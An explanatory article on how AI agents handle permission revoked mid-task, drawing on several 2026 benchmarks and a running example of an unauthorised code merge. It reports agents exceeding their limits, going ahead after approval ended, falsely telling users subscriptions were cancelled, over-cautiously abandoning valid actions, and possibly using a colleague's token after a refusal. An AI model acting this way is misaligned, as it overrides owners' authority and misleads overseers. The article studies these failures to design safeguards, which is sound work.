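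Another of Munirathinam's tests is closer to Dana's situation. When the agent connected, the server displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs where its instructions didn't mention authorisation, but went ahead in four of five when they included a claim that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini withdrew either way. Five runs are very few, but the result is relevant because Dana's instruction from Monday includes a similar claim and will still be in the agent's notes on Friday. A notice about her access should therefore state plainly that it overrides her earlier instruction.

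Sometimes the model has no chance to respond to a revocation. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents built with LangChain requested a change and waited for a person to approve it. During the wait, the ticket or something else the approval depended on changed. Once the approval arrived, LangChain made the requested change without giving the model another turn, so the model could not have prevented it. All 28 changes went through without authority.

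### Giving the model a decision instead of a history

A company could give the agent a log of every permission granted or withdrawn since Monday and let it work out whether it may still merge. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

In one example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organisation then revokes the permission it gave the agent's manager. As in recursive revocation, the export may go ahead only if the agent also has authority that didn't come through the manager.

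The researchers built pairs of such histories. Everyone has the same access in both, and the same revocation and request follow, but the request should be allowed in one and denied in the other. A model scored only if it got both answers right. Given a short extract of the history, four open-weight models each got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current request, they got 15 or 16 right.

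The low scores may not reflect poor reasoning, because the extracts were limited to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and could leave out the permission that decided the case. But in a separate test, models gave wrong answers even when their saved notes contained enough information for a simple program to decide correctly.

For Dana's task, the agent's platform should therefore look up the permissions and tell the model that Dana is no longer allowed to merge this pull request. The model can then explain the problem or prepare a handover without working out who gave permission to whom.

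More reasoning doesn't seem to be a substitute. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them. In the tests, the agent was technically able to take the forbidden action, but it could also finish the task without it.

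Agents exceeded their limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate was 19.3% when the models reasoned briefly and 19.1% when they reasoned at length, though the effect of longer reasoning varied by model. The limits stayed the same throughout each task, so these runs didn't test revocation. But an agent that often exceeds limits it received at the start is unlikely to reliably follow limits that change while it works.

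### Full marks for an unauthorised change

Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete. To test how this measure works when permission ends mid-task, Santos-Grueiro used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests and another model plays the customer. The benchmark's official scorer checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

The test used three requests from the benchmark: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. Santos-Grueiro added a rule requiring the agent to have a current approval to act on the account, and stored that approval outside the shop's database. Each model attempted each request once under each condition.

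When the approval ended just before the agent's first change, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma went ahead in all 12 runs. The official scorer counted every run as a success because it compares only the database, which doesn't show whether an agent had permission to change an address.

When the same four models looked up the approval and learned that it had ended, they never made the change. The scorer counted none of those runs as a success.

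The results are a warning to anyone who uses a completion score for tasks in which permission can change. A company that chose its agent by that score would favour one that ignored revocations, and a developer who trained a model on it would reward the model for ignoring them. If Dana's company counts merged pull requests, Friday's unauthorised merge improves the agent's record. The late revocations aren't evidence that the models behaved badly, since the approval ended after their last chance to check it. They aren't really a criticism of τ-bench either, because its designers never included an approval that could end.

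A better test would record separately whether the task succeeded and whether the agent was authorized to make each change. If the agent's permission had ended, the test would count stopping as correct.

The test also needs runs in which nothing has changed, because an agent that refuses everything never makes an unauthorised change. In a simpler experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave models a prepared action and the result of a validity check, and they could only approve or abandon the action. GPT approved 4 of 215 actions marked invalid, but it abandoned all 54 valid ones. Sonnet approved no invalid actions and abandoned 32 of the 54 valid ones, while Qwen approved nearly everything.

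GPT's stated reason was a preference for checking again, which the experiment didn't allow. In the main study, which used ordinary tools, GPT completed all 72 tasks in which nothing changed, so this much caution may come mostly from the artificial choice.

### Publishing code after losing approval

The experiment most like Dana's merge used OpenHands, the coding agent. Santos-Grueiro asked it to fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library for web communication, then test the code and publish it to production. The agent had a separate approval to publish to staging, an environment where teams try out software before releasing it. Santos-Grueiro told it which command to use for checking approvals, and to use staging if it lost approval for production.

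GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice under every condition, which gives 12 runs per condition:

| What happened to the production approval | Did the release service check it? | Result of the 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | Yes | All published to production |
| It ended without notice | No | All published to production |
| It ended without notice | Yes | 11 published to staging and 1 stopped |
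| It ended and the agent received notice | Yes | All published to staging |

When the approval ended without notice and the service checked it, none of the agents ran the status command before first trying to publish, although the instructions named that command. The agents changed course only after the service refused the attempt. The code passed its tests in every run, including the unauthorised ones, so a reviewer who looked only at the software would have found nothing wrong.

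The service's check was bound to prevent unauthorised publication, so the more useful result is that the agents followed the fallback in their instructions after the service refused them. But that doesn't show that an agent without a named fallback would find a safe alternative or avoid an unsafe one. Two tasks are also a narrow basis for predicting how agents behave in a real company.

Qwen and Gemma rarely published anything, even when their approval was still valid. Most of their runs hit a request limit or ended in an error. An agent that never reaches the publishing step has no chance to respect or ignore a revocation, so these runs are weak evidence of how either model would respond to one.

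### What an agent should do after a refusal

Suppose GitHub rejects Friday's merge because Dana no longer has access. Her agent should stop trying to merge and should not look for another credential. It should report that the merge didn't happen and continue only with work that someone has separately authorised.

That last rule conflicts with coding agents' useful habit of trying something else when a command fails. A permission error can look like another technical problem to work around. The agent may be running on a machine that also stores a deploy key or Sam's personal token, and either might work. But the company put the key there for some other purpose, and Sam never agreed to this merge. If the agent used Sam's token, GitHub would also record him as the person who made the merge.

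Zhang and colleagues built their tests on the same distinction: an agent's ability to delete files in a workspace doesn't give it permission to delete them. Likewise, an agent's ability to read a token doesn't give it permission to use it.

After some refusals, an agent should try to recover rather than stop. If a service rejects a change because someone has edited the record, the agent can read the new version and, if necessary, get a new approval. Santos-Grueiro's main study included 108 runs per model in which authority changed and the service enforced the rule. The agent could legitimately recover in 42 of them, for example by waiting for an unfinished step. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's provider refused the other 13 runs, so Fable recovered in every run where it had the chance.

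In the remaining 66 runs, the approval was gone or the run had been cancelled, and the agent could not restore its authority. These were also the changes its ordinary tools couldn't reveal, so an agent then needs an error message that shows whether to recover or stop.

In the LangChain tests with a check in place, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma read the current records after a refusal before trying again in all 20 of their runs. They then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

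The agent's report has to be accurate about what failed. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents tried to cancel subscriptions while the provider put obstacles in their way, such as an exit survey or an offer to pause. The subscription was still active at the end of 440 of these runs, and in 184 of those the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. One very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, accounted for 108 of the false reports, so the overall rate is a poor guide to stronger agents. But several larger models also made false reports, including OLMo-3.1-32B, which made 24.

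Dana's agent could easily make a similar error by posting Monday's prepared announcement after GitHub has refused the merge. Its report should instead name the failed action, give the reason GitHub returned, and list anything that had already taken effect. The report should go to the person the platform names for suspended tasks.

Asking Dana what to do isn't enough, because she can't authorise the merge once her access has ended. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user always knew the limits and refused anything outside them, whereas Dana may not know that her access has ended, or may want the merge anyway.

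A fallback also needs authority that doesn't depend on the revoked permission. In the OpenHands test, the approval for staging was separate from the one for production, so it remained valid. Suppose Dana had told her agent on Monday to push the code to another branch if the merge failed. That instruction depends on the access she lost on Wednesday. But a standing company rule that lets the agent record its test results for the release team could still apply.

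Companies should put all this in the agent's instructions, since agents whose prompts stated the rule did best. One sentence might be enough: "If a service refuses an action because permission has ended, stop that action, report the refusal, and use only credentials you were given for this task." Removing spare keys and tokens from the machines where agents run is also worthwhile, in case an agent doesn't follow the instruction.

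### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and several principles in them apply to Dana's agent without mentioning credentials.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines all or part of a task. Claude should be open that it isn't helping, but it doesn't have to say why. When a merge fails, a colleague most needs to know the reason, so a company should explicitly ask Claude to give it. Anthropic also generally holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. Searching a machine for a spare token after a refusal would be unrequested, even if Dana requested the merge itself.

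In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models working as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, lists staying within bounds and keeping users informed among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

These principles favour stopping when access is refused, but an agent could still wrongly argue that the choice of credential is one of the missing details it is supposed to fill in. A specific rule against using credentials that nobody supplied for the task would close that gap.

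Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains why a developer might hesitate to write such a rule. Specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on broad principles and keeps absolute rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

The case for a specific rule about credentials seems strong, because an agent can usually tell whether someone gave it a token for the current task, and a company can easily test whether the agent follows the rule. Emergencies are the obvious exception, and a company can plan for them by issuing an emergency credential in advance.

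Guidelines can't guarantee behaviour, particularly over long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. It also notes that the persistence that helps such a model solve hard problems gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

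Developers also expect customers to have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* tells customers to protect their data with access permissions, authentication and data separation. For Dana's company, that means notifying the agent on Friday that her access has ended and making sure the merge fails even if the agent attempts it anyway.
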